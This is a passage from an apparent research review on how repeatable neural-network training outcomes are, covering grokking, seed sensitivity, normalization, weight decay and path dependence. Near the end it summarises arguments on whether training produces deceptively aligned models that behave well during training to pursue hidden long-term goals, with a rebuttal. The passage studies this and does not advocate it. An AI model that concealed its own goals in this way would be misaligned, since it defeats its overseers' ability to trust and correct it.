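| Add two numbers modulo 67 | 570 | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

#### From disorder to order

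One run of the main task, the comparison of odd and even numbers, had learned its training examples by epoch 375. Before about epoch 5,000, pulses of higher or lower weight decay changed when the model generalized, but not consistently. A strong pulse might delay generalization while a weaker pulse of the same sign brought it forward. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, the effects became ordered, with more weight decay leading to earlier generalization, less leading to later, and larger pulses having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance then and did not reach 90 percent for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

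To check this pattern across runs, Lin and Wang measured how well a straight line related the size of a pulse to the shift it caused. With only five sizes, even randomly ordered shifts give an average $R^2$ of 1/4, so they rescaled the result:

$$R^2_{\text{corr}}=\frac{R^2-1/4}{1-1/4}.$$

Chance would give a value of 0 on average, and a perfect line would give 1. The average over the 30 main-task runs rose during the plateau and approached 1 near its end. A slow shrinkage of the whole network is a poor explanation, because the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 percent of its value at the start of the plateau, and changes in size were almost unrelated to changes in the ordering.

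Another way to look for hidden progress during grokking is to test only the part of a network's output that follows the correct rule. In the main task, this measure began to improve only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did, whereas the pulses detected a change much earlier.

#### Where the network ends up

The team then measured the loss barrier between each branch and its undisturbed run, taking each network at the point where it first reached 95 percent test accuracy. Early pulses often led to large barriers. With later pulses, the barriers fell toward zero, but the pulses still sped up or delayed generalization.

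Lin and Wang call this the canalization of solution selection. In Waddington's landscape, a late push no longer sends the ball into another valley but can still move it forward or back along the valley floor. They interpret the late plateau as a slow drift through a connected region of solutions. Boursier and colleagues also describe such a drift in their 2025 theory of grokking.

The word "canalization" is reasonable here if we apply it to one trait, the solution, which becomes less sensitive to pulses of a given size as training proceeds. The time of generalization stays sensitive, though its response becomes more predictable. These two changes need not happen at the same time. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the timing effects became ordered.

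In a version of the experiment that used a different kind of regularization, an $\ell_1$ penalty, more regularization again led to earlier generalization, but the effects lined up by dose only close to the time of generalization. Barriers in the training loss collapsed late, while barriers in the test loss were near zero for most of the period.

#### Too little time, or a real change?

Lin and Wang tested whether late pulses look harmless only because the run is almost over. In three main-task runs, they compared pulses 500 epochs apart and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. The weights moved in visibly different directions from those of the undisturbed run after the earlier pulses, but the directions largely overlapped after the later ones. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this difference, because the pulses were only 500 epochs apart.

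This does not show that the disturbed networks returned to their original path, because the comparison recorded their direction but not their position. A low barrier does not show it either, since the pre-trained networks had a low barrier between them but ended about 40 apart. Lin and Wang's evidence supports declining sensitivity much better than it supports homeorhesis.

#### Unusual runs

Typical grokking was rare in two of the three tasks. For the main task, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, and 177 finished with at least 95 percent test accuracy. Of these, 105 also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a rapid improvement, and they analyzed the first 30 in order of seed. For the 50-bit task, 24 of 508 runs met similar criteria, which also excluded runs whose accuracy dropped during the rise.

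These results therefore describe runs that the team chose for having a long plateau and a clean transition. The best evidence that selection did not create the pattern comes from modular addition, where the team used seeds 1 to 16 without screening and saw very consistent results. The effect also depended on the type of perturbation. On the main task, a well-timed pulse late in a selected run barely affected the solution, but changing the seed often determined whether a network generalized within the 10,000 epochs allowed.

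Some branches had not reached 95 percent accuracy by epoch 40,000, so the team could not calculate a barrier for them. Some main-task runs had many such branches. If the pulses diverted these networks the most, the remaining barriers understate how much a pulse can change the outcome.

All three tasks are small puzzles with exact answers, and performance on each improves sharply once. Lin and Wang acknowledge that more complex tasks may have several stages of improvement or no plateau, and so no single time of generalization to measure. Their results demonstrate the method well but provide little evidence about when a large language model's behavior becomes fixed.

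### Do different networks follow the same path?

The experiments so far compare a network with a disturbed copy of itself. *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with different designs. A manifold is a curved surface or its equivalent in more dimensions, and "low-dimensional" means that a few coordinates can describe most of the differences between points on it.

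They represented each checkpoint by its outputs instead of its weights, so they could compare networks with different architectures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten categories, so a network's predictions for all the images consist of 450,000 independent numbers. Training moves a network from a point near "ignorance," where every category has equal probability, toward "truth," where each image's correct category has probability 1.

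The team trained 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, augmentation or seed. After removing faulty runs, they had 151,407 checkpoints. They measured the distance between two checkpoints $p$ and $q$ as

$$d_B(p,q)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)},$$

where $p_n(c)$ is the probability that $p$ gives to category $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero when the predictions are identical. They then made a map of the checkpoints that preserved these distances as well as possible. Three dimensions accounted for 76 percent of the structure, on a measure called explained stress, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98 percent.

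Networks train at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues compared them at equal progress toward the correct labels instead of after equal training time. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design but moved along it faster. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths, while the optimizer and regularization method had little effect on the path.

They also started some networks from very different predictions, for instance by first training them on random labels. Once these networks began to learn the correct labels, their paths soon merged with those of the others. This is the closest evidence to homeorhesis in this section, because networks that began far from the usual path joined it. However, these paths describe the networks' outputs on training images, so their weights could have remained far apart.

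#### Why the paths are alike

A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), attributes the shared path mainly to the task. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain why they follow the same path. Linear models trained on the same images also passed through a similar region, although they never fitted the data perfectly.

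Linear models are simple enough to analyze exactly. Images vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, overall brightness may vary a lot and a fine pattern in one corner very little. If $\lambda_i$ measures the variation in direction $i$, the share of the initial error that remains in that direction after $t$ steps is

$$(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, that $\lambda_1$ is 1, and that each later $\lambda_i$ is about 37 percent of the one before. After 20 steps, almost no error remains in the first direction. About 2 percent remains in the second, 25 percent in the third, 60 percent in the fourth and 83 percent in the fifth. Runs with different starting weights remove their errors in the same order, so most of their visible progress takes place in the same few directions.

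Mao and colleagues show that larger initial weights, relative to the weights the model has to learn, also spread the paths out, as does training for more steps. Their proofs cover linear models and some closely related ones. The same explanation plausibly applies to deep networks, because the two kinds of path look similar, but the proofs do not establish this.

#### Phases in language models

Language models also pass through similar stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, and each was trained on one of two large text collections.

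At each checkpoint the team tried to predict the probability that a model gave to a word from three simple quantities. One was the word's overall frequency. Another was its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the four words before it. The last was how close its meaning was to the meanings of the preceding words. They found three phases:

1. Frequency quickly becomes a strong influence, and similarity of meaning also begins to matter.
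2. Frequency becomes less important, and 5-gram probability becomes more important.
3. The influences change more slowly and begin to level off.

When the influence of frequency peaked, the three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. Later, they still explained at least half of it, even in the largest models.

All the models went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, while in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one entered later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may itself force models through these phases. Their Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on about 2 billion tokens each, so the evidence for those designs covers only the early part of a normal training run.

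### One path, different endpoints

Networks can follow the same path and still end up different, as the two-weight model from earlier shows. If one copy starts with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, and another with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$, their predictions for the training example are identical at every step and finish at 1. But for a new example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first trained copy predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. Any map based on the training example would show a single path with a single endpoint, and longer training would not bring the predictions for the new example together.

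The CIFAR-10 networks had the same problem on a larger scale. The median error on the training images was between 0 and 1.5 percent for all six kinds of network, so they finished close together on a map of training predictions. On new images, the median error ranged from 9.6 percent for a large residual network to 39.7 percent for a fully connected one. The networks differed in architecture as well as seed, but the results show that networks with similar training predictions can perform very differently on new images.

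A map with few dimensions can also hide differences in the underlying data. The distance between two checkpoints is an average over 50,000 images. If two networks give completely different predictions for ten unusual images and the same predictions for the rest, those ten make up only 0.02 percent of the average. A skill that matters in rare cases could therefore appear in one run and not in another with almost no visible effect on either path.

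The phases of language models are an even coarser description. Fehlauer and colleagues saw the predictions of Pythia seeds move apart, yet those seeds all went through the phases that Michaelov and colleagues describe. Two models can depend on word frequency to the same degree and still make different mistakes about particular words. In the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and designs from step 80 onward. This still leaves up to 14 percent of the variation unshared, and much of the agreement probably comes from all the models learning which words are common.

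So neither a shared path nor a low barrier can tell us when a particular behavior becomes fixed. A more direct test would save checkpoints at step $t$ from many runs, finish training several times from each checkpoint with fresh random choices, and measure the behavior $Y$ at the end. The share of the final variation that the checkpoint already determines is

$$F(t)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta_t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

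If $F$ is 0, knowing the state at step $t$ does not help predict the average outcome, and if $F$ is 1, the outcome is already settled. Among the networks that learned to turn statements into questions, some runs adopted the correct rule and others a simpler, wrong one. If half of the checkpoints at step 1,000 led to the correct rule in 90 percent of continuations and the other half in 10 percent, the variance between checkpoints would be 0.16 and the total variance 0.25, so $F$ would be 0.64.

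This test would give a separate curve for each behavior, and one behavior could become fixed long before another. With 20 runs, five checkpoints from each and ten continuations per checkpoint, the test requires 1,000 partial training runs, which is practical for small networks but not for the largest language models.

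## Which parts of the training setup make outcomes more repeatable?

Normalization layers, residual connections and weight decay can all make training runs more alike, but none protects against every disturbance. Some settings help against one kind of disturbance and hurt against another. For example, a low learning rate helps two copies of a network stay similar under different training noise, but it can leave the finished network more dependent on the size of its initial weights.

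A setting can change the average outcome, the spread of outcomes between seeds, or both, but only a change in spread is relevant to buffering. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five transformers and five simpler layered networks to add numbers modulo 97. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing had similar averages, 50,800 steps for the transformers and 45,600 for the layered networks, but the standard deviations were 22,565 and 5,550. The variance ratio of about 16 is well above the 9.6 needed for good evidence with five runs each, so the difference in spread is probably real. However, the architecture may not be the cause, because the two kinds of network also used different optimizers and amounts of weight decay.

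### What each setting does to a disturbance

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ changes the multiplier for small disturbances from $1-\eta h$, with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $h$, to

$$1-\eta(h+\lambda).$$

The extra term matters most where the loss is flat, because it shrinks disturbances that would otherwise persist. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, less than 1 percent of a disturbance remains after 5,000 steps.

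In a valley, a higher learning rate removes disturbances faster, until the steps overshoot. With a curvature of 10, each step at a learning rate of 0.05 halves a disturbance, while each step at 0.25 reverses it and makes it 1.5 times as large. On a ridge, a higher rate always makes disturbances grow faster. Warm-up keeps the rate low early in training, when networks are most sensitive, which fits the finding that a longer warm-up made image networks more stable.

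Batch size controls how much new noise each step adds. Averaging over four times as many examples roughly halves the random error in the gradient. But for the same number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer steps to remove old disturbances. Kwok and colleagues cite 2023 work in which lower learning rates, larger batches and warm-up all made networks more stable to training noise.

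Normalization rescales responses inside the network to a standard average and spread. Batch normalization calculates these for each unit over the current batch, and layer normalization calculates them over the units of a layer for each example. Batch normalization cancels the effect of doubling all the weights leading into a unit. But it can also amplify noise, because dividing by a very small spread makes small fluctuations large. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the layer. Earlier research suggests that both normalization and residual connections make the loss landscape smoother, which should give disturbances fewer steep places to grow.

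### Forks and detours

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*) tested some of these components by training networks with 40 seeds per recipe. They compared the runs using a hidden Markov model, which represents training as a sequence of moves between a few states that can't be observed directly.

At each checkpoint they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, average and sparsity. The model assigns each sequence of measurements $z_t$ and states $s_t$ the probability

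$$p(s,z)=\prod_t p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,\mathcal N(z_t;\mu_{s_t},\Sigma_{s_t}).$$

The next state depends only on the current one, and the measurements in each state scatter around that state's average $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. An algorithm estimates these quantities from the runs. The team chose the number of states with a criterion that penalizes extra states, then mapped the transitions that the runs made.

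In the map for modular addition, every run of a one-layer transformer started in the same state and later reached another state with low loss. Some runs went there directly, while others passed through one or two additional states. The overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, and by either 0.59 or 2.08 at the first transition on slower routes, so runs with a moderate drop generalized earlier. In contrast, all 40 runs of ResNet-18, a standard image network, followed the same path when learning CIFAR-100.

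Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. To find detours, they regressed each run's convergence time on the share of its checkpoints in each state. On modular addition, the regression explained 98 percent of the variation in convergence time. A high figure is partly expected, because a slow run has to spend its extra time in some state. The regression also used whole runs, so it describes delays only after they have happened.

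The team then removed stabilizing components from the image network and added them to the transformer.

| Recipe | Routes through training | Typical difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, standard ResNet-18 | One | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100, no batch normalization or residual connections | Several | 0.806 |
| Modular addition, original transformer | Several | 0.496 |
| Modular addition, layer normalization added and batch size cut from 2,048 to 256 | One | 0.038 |

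The last column measures how differently two runs divide their time among the states. After the removal, 29 of the 40 image runs took a fast route, converging after 3,530 steps on average with a standard deviation of 460. Twelve runs entered a detour and took 7,260 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3,010. The counts add up to 41 because a run could do both. The modified transformer learned about 30 times faster than the original, and its timing hardly depended on the seed.

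These results show that sensitivity to the seed depended on the training setup in both tasks. Hu and colleagues changed two components at a time, so the results do not show which one was responsible. The image comparison also used different accuracy thresholds, 60 percent for the standard network and 40 percent for the stripped one.

Runs that follow a single route can still learn different things. The map records statistics of the weights but doesn't record individual answers, and the CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments disagreed on about a tenth of test images despite nearly equal accuracy. Runs can also fork without any sign of it in the loss. In five MultiBERT runs, the average weight first moved one way in two runs and the other way in three, while the loss fell at about the same rate in all five.

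### How long a network remembers its initial weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, multiplied the random initial weights of image networks by different amounts and checked whether the choice still affected accuracy after training. They trained 6,250 nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, covering 25 scales of initial weights, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds. Their measure of memory is

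$$\max_\sigma \bar A(\sigma)-\min_\sigma \bar A(\sigma),$$

where $\bar A(\sigma)$ is the test accuracy at scale $\sigma$, averaged over the seeds.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, average accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. All these networks fitted at least 99.5 percent of the training images. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, average accuracy varied by only 4.3 points.

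Normalization probably explains part of this contrast. If doubling a normalized layer's weights leaves its output unchanged, it also halves the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, so an SGD step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. The largest scale is 25 times the smallest, so the relative step shrinks 625-fold between them. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its relative step shrinks only about 25-fold.

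Das and colleagues propose measuring forgetting with a clock other than the number of epochs. For SGD without weight decay, the clock is

$$\mathcal T=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2,$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. It represents the accumulated effect of noisy steps of finite size. The table applies it to six of their recipes, ignoring the gradual decline in the learning rate.

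| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Clock after 300 epochs | Spread in accuracy across scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 22.8 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 23.8 points |
| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 points |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 points |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 points |

The spread falls almost steadily as the clock advances, even though batch size and learning rate vary. The clock also explains why longer training did not help at the lowest learning rate. Training for 5,000 epochs with batches of 128 advanced the clock only to 0.012, and the spread stayed near 26 points. That test used one seed per scale.

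The clock for weight decay is $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$, the weight-decay setting multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the spread was 17.4 points with a weight decay of 0.001 (a clock of about 0.94) and less than 1 point with a weight decay of 0.005 (about 4.7). In a direction where the loss is perfectly flat, 39 percent of an initial difference would remain at the lower setting and 1 percent at the higher one, which roughly matches the pattern in the spreads. The clocks come from much simpler models than these networks, and Das and colleagues present them as a way to organize the results, not as a theorem.

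Small steps and large batches add little noise, so copies of a network stay close together, but the network also retains more of the influence of its initial scale. A training recipe can therefore be well canalized against training noise but poorly against a change in initial scale, which helps reconcile the findings about learning rate and batch size.

Sensitivity to scale is also separate from sensitivity to the seed. With batches of 16, SGD networks finished with a validation accuracy of 89.0 percent at the smallest scale and 69.9 percent at the largest, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.2 and 0.3 points. Adam networks finished at 87.9 and 88.6 percent, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 points. By this measure, SGD was almost as repeatable as Adam across seeds, even though the scale changed its accuracy by 19 points.

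The rule for choosing a checkpoint also affects repeatability. For Adam with batches of 128 and the smallest initial scale, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 2.2 points at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 points at the end of training. The lowest loss came at very different times in different runs, sometimes early in training.

A well-tuned standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation reached 94.2 percent accuracy at a batch size of 128. Accuracy differed by 0.0 percentage points between the smallest and largest scales. The networks could still have reached different solutions of equal accuracy depending on the seed, so this result doesn't show that their initial weights had no lasting effect.

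### Units regulated by their neighbors

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tried to make networks more coherent by adding a fixed rule to each layer. They adapted the rule from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. They call this lateral inhibition, a term for units suppressing their neighbors, though their rule can also excite units.

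Each unit has a place on a grid. The rule takes the average activity $m$ of the eight neighboring positions in the layer's input and combines it with the unit's own output $z$, where both lie between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the regulated output is

$$y=(1-z)\,B(m)+z\,S(m).$$

The birth function $B$ is high when about five of the eight neighbors are active, and the survival function $S$ is high when about three are. Training changes the layer's weights but not the rule.

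Cohen and Gilmore tested repeatability in small image classifiers learning handwritten digits, comparing plain networks with networks that had inhibition. For each design, they made pairs of networks by adding tiny random changes, from one ten-thousandth down to one hundred-millionth, to one set of initial weights. Both members of a pair trained on the same batches with hardware noise switched off, and half of the training images had wrong labels. With no added change, the members ended identical. After 30 epochs, paired plain networks disagreed on 2.3 to 3.1 percent of test images, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 percent for networks with inhibition, across 25 pairs of each design.

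Making the starting points even closer did not make the plain networks more repeatable. If disagreement follows $\varepsilon^{\gamma}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the initial change, an exponent $\gamma$ of 1 means that a tenfold smaller change gives tenfold less disagreement, and an exponent near 0 means that shrinking the change barely reduces it. One possible cause is a riddled basin. A basin is the set of starting points that lead to the same outcome, and it is riddled if points leading elsewhere lie arbitrarily close to every point in it. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) uses a two-layer network trained on eight random examples to argue that training can meet the mathematical conditions for riddling.

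When training continued to 100 epochs, the plain networks began to memorize the wrong labels. Their accuracy fell from 91.7 to 65.5 percent, and their disagreement rose from 2.7 to 25.7 percent. Networks with inhibition stayed near 95 percent accuracy and below 0.2 percent disagreement. Inhibition may therefore improve repeatability partly by preventing memorization, which stronger weight decay might also do. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because inhibition still reduced disagreement several-fold when the labels were correct. With correct labels, however, accuracy was slightly lower with inhibition (98.4 percent) than without it (99.0 percent). The 25 pairs of each design all came from a single starting point, so they are not independent tests.

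Inhibition also made networks that started from unrelated seeds more alike internally. Cohen and Gilmore compared units at the same position in different ten-layer networks. With inhibition, the units' responses correlated at 0.96 in the first hidden layer and 0.82 in the last, while in plain networks the correlation was near zero. Averaging the weights of five networks gave 88.8 percent accuracy with inhibition and chance accuracy without it. Tying each unit to a place in the image makes it much harder for units to swap positions between runs.

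Some of this agreement exists before training. In the early layers, much of the agreement in broad patterns was already present. In the deeper layers, training produced most of the agreement under the chosen rule, raising it from 0.11 to 0.83. Another rule gave higher agreement in the deeper layers after training, 0.95, but the untrained networks had already reached 0.91. Comparing only trained networks would have wrongly suggested that this other rule does more to make learning repeatable.

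### Training on brackets before text

Cheng and colleagues trained language models on symbolic data before text, a technique called pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues reported in 2025 that pre-pretraining on strings of brackets reduced the amount of text a billion-weight model needed by 33 percent, but that figure came from one run.

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated each experiment with three seeds. They used six natural languages, four artificial ones and models with 253 million to 884 million weights. With the smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and one of two ways of dividing text into tokens. Pre-pretraining helped all three runs in 20 combinations and hurt all three in six. In the other 22, the result depended on the seed.

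If pre-pretraining had no effect and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, about six combinations would gain in all three runs and about six would lose in all three. The 20 consistent gains suggest a real average benefit, particularly for English, where seven of eight combinations improved in every run. The comparison is rough because many combinations shared the same baseline runs. Even with an average benefit, a single run would often have given the wrong impression of a particular setup.

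*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) found more consistent benefits in models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. At the three smaller sizes, training on a bracket language raised average scores on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. The same amount of extra training on ordinary text made little difference, so the bracket language probably caused the improvement.

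However, Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain "stable" if its average exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints from the second half of training. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so they can agree closely even if another seed would give a different result. Only one setting, a 3-billion-weight model trained mainly on web text, had three seeds. The other settings had too few seeds to tell whether a small loss came from the data or from chance.

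Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that small batches may have made earlier results noisy. Their own batches contained about 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 65,000 for Riazhskykh and colleagues, so each step was much less noisy. But both teams trained for 10,000 steps, so the larger batches also supplied 32 times as much text. Model size is a weaker explanation, because the two studies used overlapping model sizes and the smallest models in the less stable study showed its most consistent gains. To isolate batch size, researchers would have to vary it while holding the model and total text fixed, with many seeds at each setting.

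### Do larger models follow the same loss curve?

Model size changes how low the loss gets, but it may not change the shape of the loss curve. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each trained for about the length that makes best use of its computing budget. When they rescaled every curve so that the loss and the computation used both equaled 1 at the end of training, the curves almost coincided. If the learning rate declined during training, the rescaled curves differed less between model sizes than a single model's curve did between random seeds.

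The curves for different model sizes did not match when the team scaled the hyperparameters poorly, so a match can serve as a check on a training recipe. The match shows that changing the size has a predictable effect on the average outcome. It does not show that larger models vary less between seeds, or that models on the same curve develop the same circuits. Even runs of one model can have nearly identical losses and different internal organization, so a shared curve between sizes is weak evidence about structure.

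### Is any component a capacitor?

Researchers can test whether a component acts as a buffer by applying the same unscreened disturbances with and without it. Weight decay passes this test most clearly. Das and colleagues varied only the strength of weight decay, using the same five initial scales each time, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. The spread in accuracy fell from 23.8 points without weight decay to 17.4, then to less than 1, and to 0.3 at the strongest setting.

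An evolutionary capacitor only hides variation, whereas weight decay can erase a difference in the weights, and turning it off afterward would not bring the difference back. Normalization is more like a capacitor. Two layers whose weights differ only in scale give the same output after normalization, but they would give different outputs if someone removed it from the trained network. This is a simple form of cryptic variation, though a difference in scale is much less interesting than a difference in what two networks have learned.

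Hu and colleagues did not test for such a release, because they removed normalization before training began. Their seeds were unscreened, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that normalization and residual connections together buffer the course of training. But the image recipe was standard for networks with these components, and other learning rates might have suited the stripped network better. Retuning each version separately would show how much of the instability came from losing a buffer and how much from unsuitable settings.

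Lateral inhibition also passes a narrow version of the test, which covers only tiny changes to one starting point. To look for a release, Cohen and Gilmore would have to switch off lateral inhibition partway through training and see whether nearly identical networks then diverged.

### Repeating the same fault

A training setup can be repeatable and still produce bad results. The SGD networks with large initial weights finished near 70 percent accuracy with every seed, so running more seeds would only have confirmed the poor outcome.

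In a more extreme case, Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks that failed to generalize within 400,000 steps with any of five seeds. They suggest in one place that the networks got stuck on a memorized solution, and in another that weight decay stopped them from memorizing at all. Their results list no step at which these networks fitted the training data, which favors the second explanation. Four-layer networks with twice the width, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay generalized with all five seeds.

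Eight-layer networks with residual connections, layer normalization and greater width generalized in three of five runs. These features improved the average outcome over that of the four-layer networks, which failed to generalize, but made the outcome less repeatable.

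## What would decanalization mean for predicting what a model learns?

When some runs of a training recipe succeed and others fail, as with Manir and Rupa's eight-layer networks, we can roughly estimate the next run's odds of success but not predict its result.

Decanalization can appear as a wider spread of outcomes, so that runs that used to score within a point of one another now differ by five. The distribution of outcomes may also develop a second peak, as when some runs learn the required exam format and others do not. Or outcomes may start to depend on changes that used to make no difference, such as a new graphics processor or a slightly higher learning rate. As in any comparison of canalization, the test and the perturbations have to stay the same.

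Decanalization can also be a sign of progress. When a skill is out of reach for every training run, all the runs fail, and the first improvement may be that a few succeed, which makes the results more varied.

### The odds, the next run and the finished model

Suppose 30 percent of a recipe's runs learn a shortcut. A researcher who has trained hundreds of them can predict that about 30 of the next 100 runs will learn it, but predicting any single run is much harder. The best guess is that the next run won't learn the shortcut, and that guess is wrong 30 percent of the time. Once the run is finished, the researcher can test the model directly and has little need for the 30 percent figure.

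Decanalization mainly makes it harder to predict what a single future run will learn. Estimating the distribution of outcomes across runs also takes more runs, because a few no longer represent the rest. A finished model is no harder to examine.

### Path dependence

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) uses "path dependence" to mean how much a finished model's behavior depends on the details of its training, and describes two extremes.

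| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Learn different circuits early and end up different | End up much alike, whatever order they learn things in |
| Late training | Broad properties stay roughly constant | Broad properties often change drastically |
| Early circuits | Survive to the end | Often give way to new ones |
| Explaining the outcome | Requires working through the order of learning | A fixed preference, such as one for small circuits, may be enough |

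Canalization against changes of seed concerns only the first row, but the other rows also matter for prediction. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is a good guide to the final model, but a laboratory that copies another's recipe inexactly may get a model with different properties. If path dependence is low, inexact copying does little harm, but late changes may invalidate the halfway check.

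Hebbar and Hubinger warn that these properties may vary separately, and say they grouped them on an unproven guess that the properties are correlated. They also leave open whether consistency between runs comes at the expense of consistency over time, as a single scale from high to low would imply.

Lin and Wang's grokking experiments suggest that decanalization need not make what a model learns unpredictable. Whether a network generalized depended heavily on the seed, and many of the networks that did generalize first stayed at chance accuracy for a long time. Checking internal structure might have predicted more than measuring accuracy, since the weight-decay pulses revealed a change well before accuracy improved.

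One reply to the post argued that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not, which fits the evidence on normalization, weight decay and learning rates. If the reply is right, engineers can treat path dependence as something to adjust rather than as a general property of neural networks.

### What each extreme implies for deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) assumes a model capable enough to understand its training process and compares three kinds of model that would all do well:

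- An internally aligned model has the training objective itself as its goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model's goal points to its own understanding of what the trainers want.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and pursues the training objective as a means to it.

They would look almost the same in training, so the argument depends on which kind training tends to produce. Determining that requires different reasoning at each extreme of path dependence.

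If path dependence is high, predicting what a model learns requires following its training step by step. Early training gives the model rough proxy goals while its knowledge of the world improves. Eventually it understands the training objective better than its proxies reflect. Training could close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that understanding, which gives corrigible alignment. Or it could make the proxies long-term, so that the model does well in training in order to pursue them later. Hubinger considers the second change easier, because a pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. For example, "whatever this person says" and "whatever the person in that chair says" may agree throughout training but differ afterward.

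If path dependence is low, one can compare the finished models without considering the route training took to reach them. Hubinger argues that a preference for simple models would favor deception, because almost any long-term goal gives a model reason to deceive, so the goal can be very simple. A preference for fast computation would favor alignment, because a deceptive model has to work out that cooperating during training serves its goal. But he expects that a strong preference for speed would make models less capable, so developers would be unlikely to rely on it. He concludes that training favors deception whether path dependence is high or low.

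In a reply to Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk disputes each step. He argues that a proxy goal can become long-term only in a model that can already plan over the long term, so the model might become aligned first. The model may also improve its understanding of the training objective because it already uses that understanding as its goal, in which case no gap develops between the two. On simplicity, a deceptive model must also represent the training objective to pursue it as a means, and an aligned model could point to the same representation with little added complexity. This last point seriously weakens the simplicity argument, but neither side had measurements.

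However likely deception is, path dependence affects how it would be distributed across models. If path dependence is high, one laboratory's model might be deceptive while another's, trained with nearly the same recipe, is not. If it is low, models trained with similar recipes might all be deceptive, but a thorough inspection of one finished model would be informative about the others.

### Random seeds and deliberate changes

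Changing the seed tests only random perturbations. If all but one in $10^{15}$ seeds led to the same outcome, no feasible number of runs would reveal the exception. But picking one possibility out of $10^{15}$ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$, and a simple deliberate change to training, such as a temporary penalty on large weights, could easily steer the outcome that strongly. Training can therefore reach the same outcome from almost every seed and still be very sensitive to a chosen intervention.

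Some people would not call such a system path-dependent, because chance alone practically never changes the result. Canalization is defined relative to a stated perturbation, which avoids this disagreement. Training can be canalized against changes of random seed but not against deliberate changes to the data.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, provide a test of sorts. Their method measures how quantities that describe a network's internal structure respond when certain training examples count for slightly more. They collect these responses, called susceptibilities, in a matrix $\chi$. A small change $dh$ in the weighting of the data then changes the structure by about

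$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

To steer training, they choose the structural change they want and solve for the data:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest reweighting that does the job.

#### Choosing between two rules

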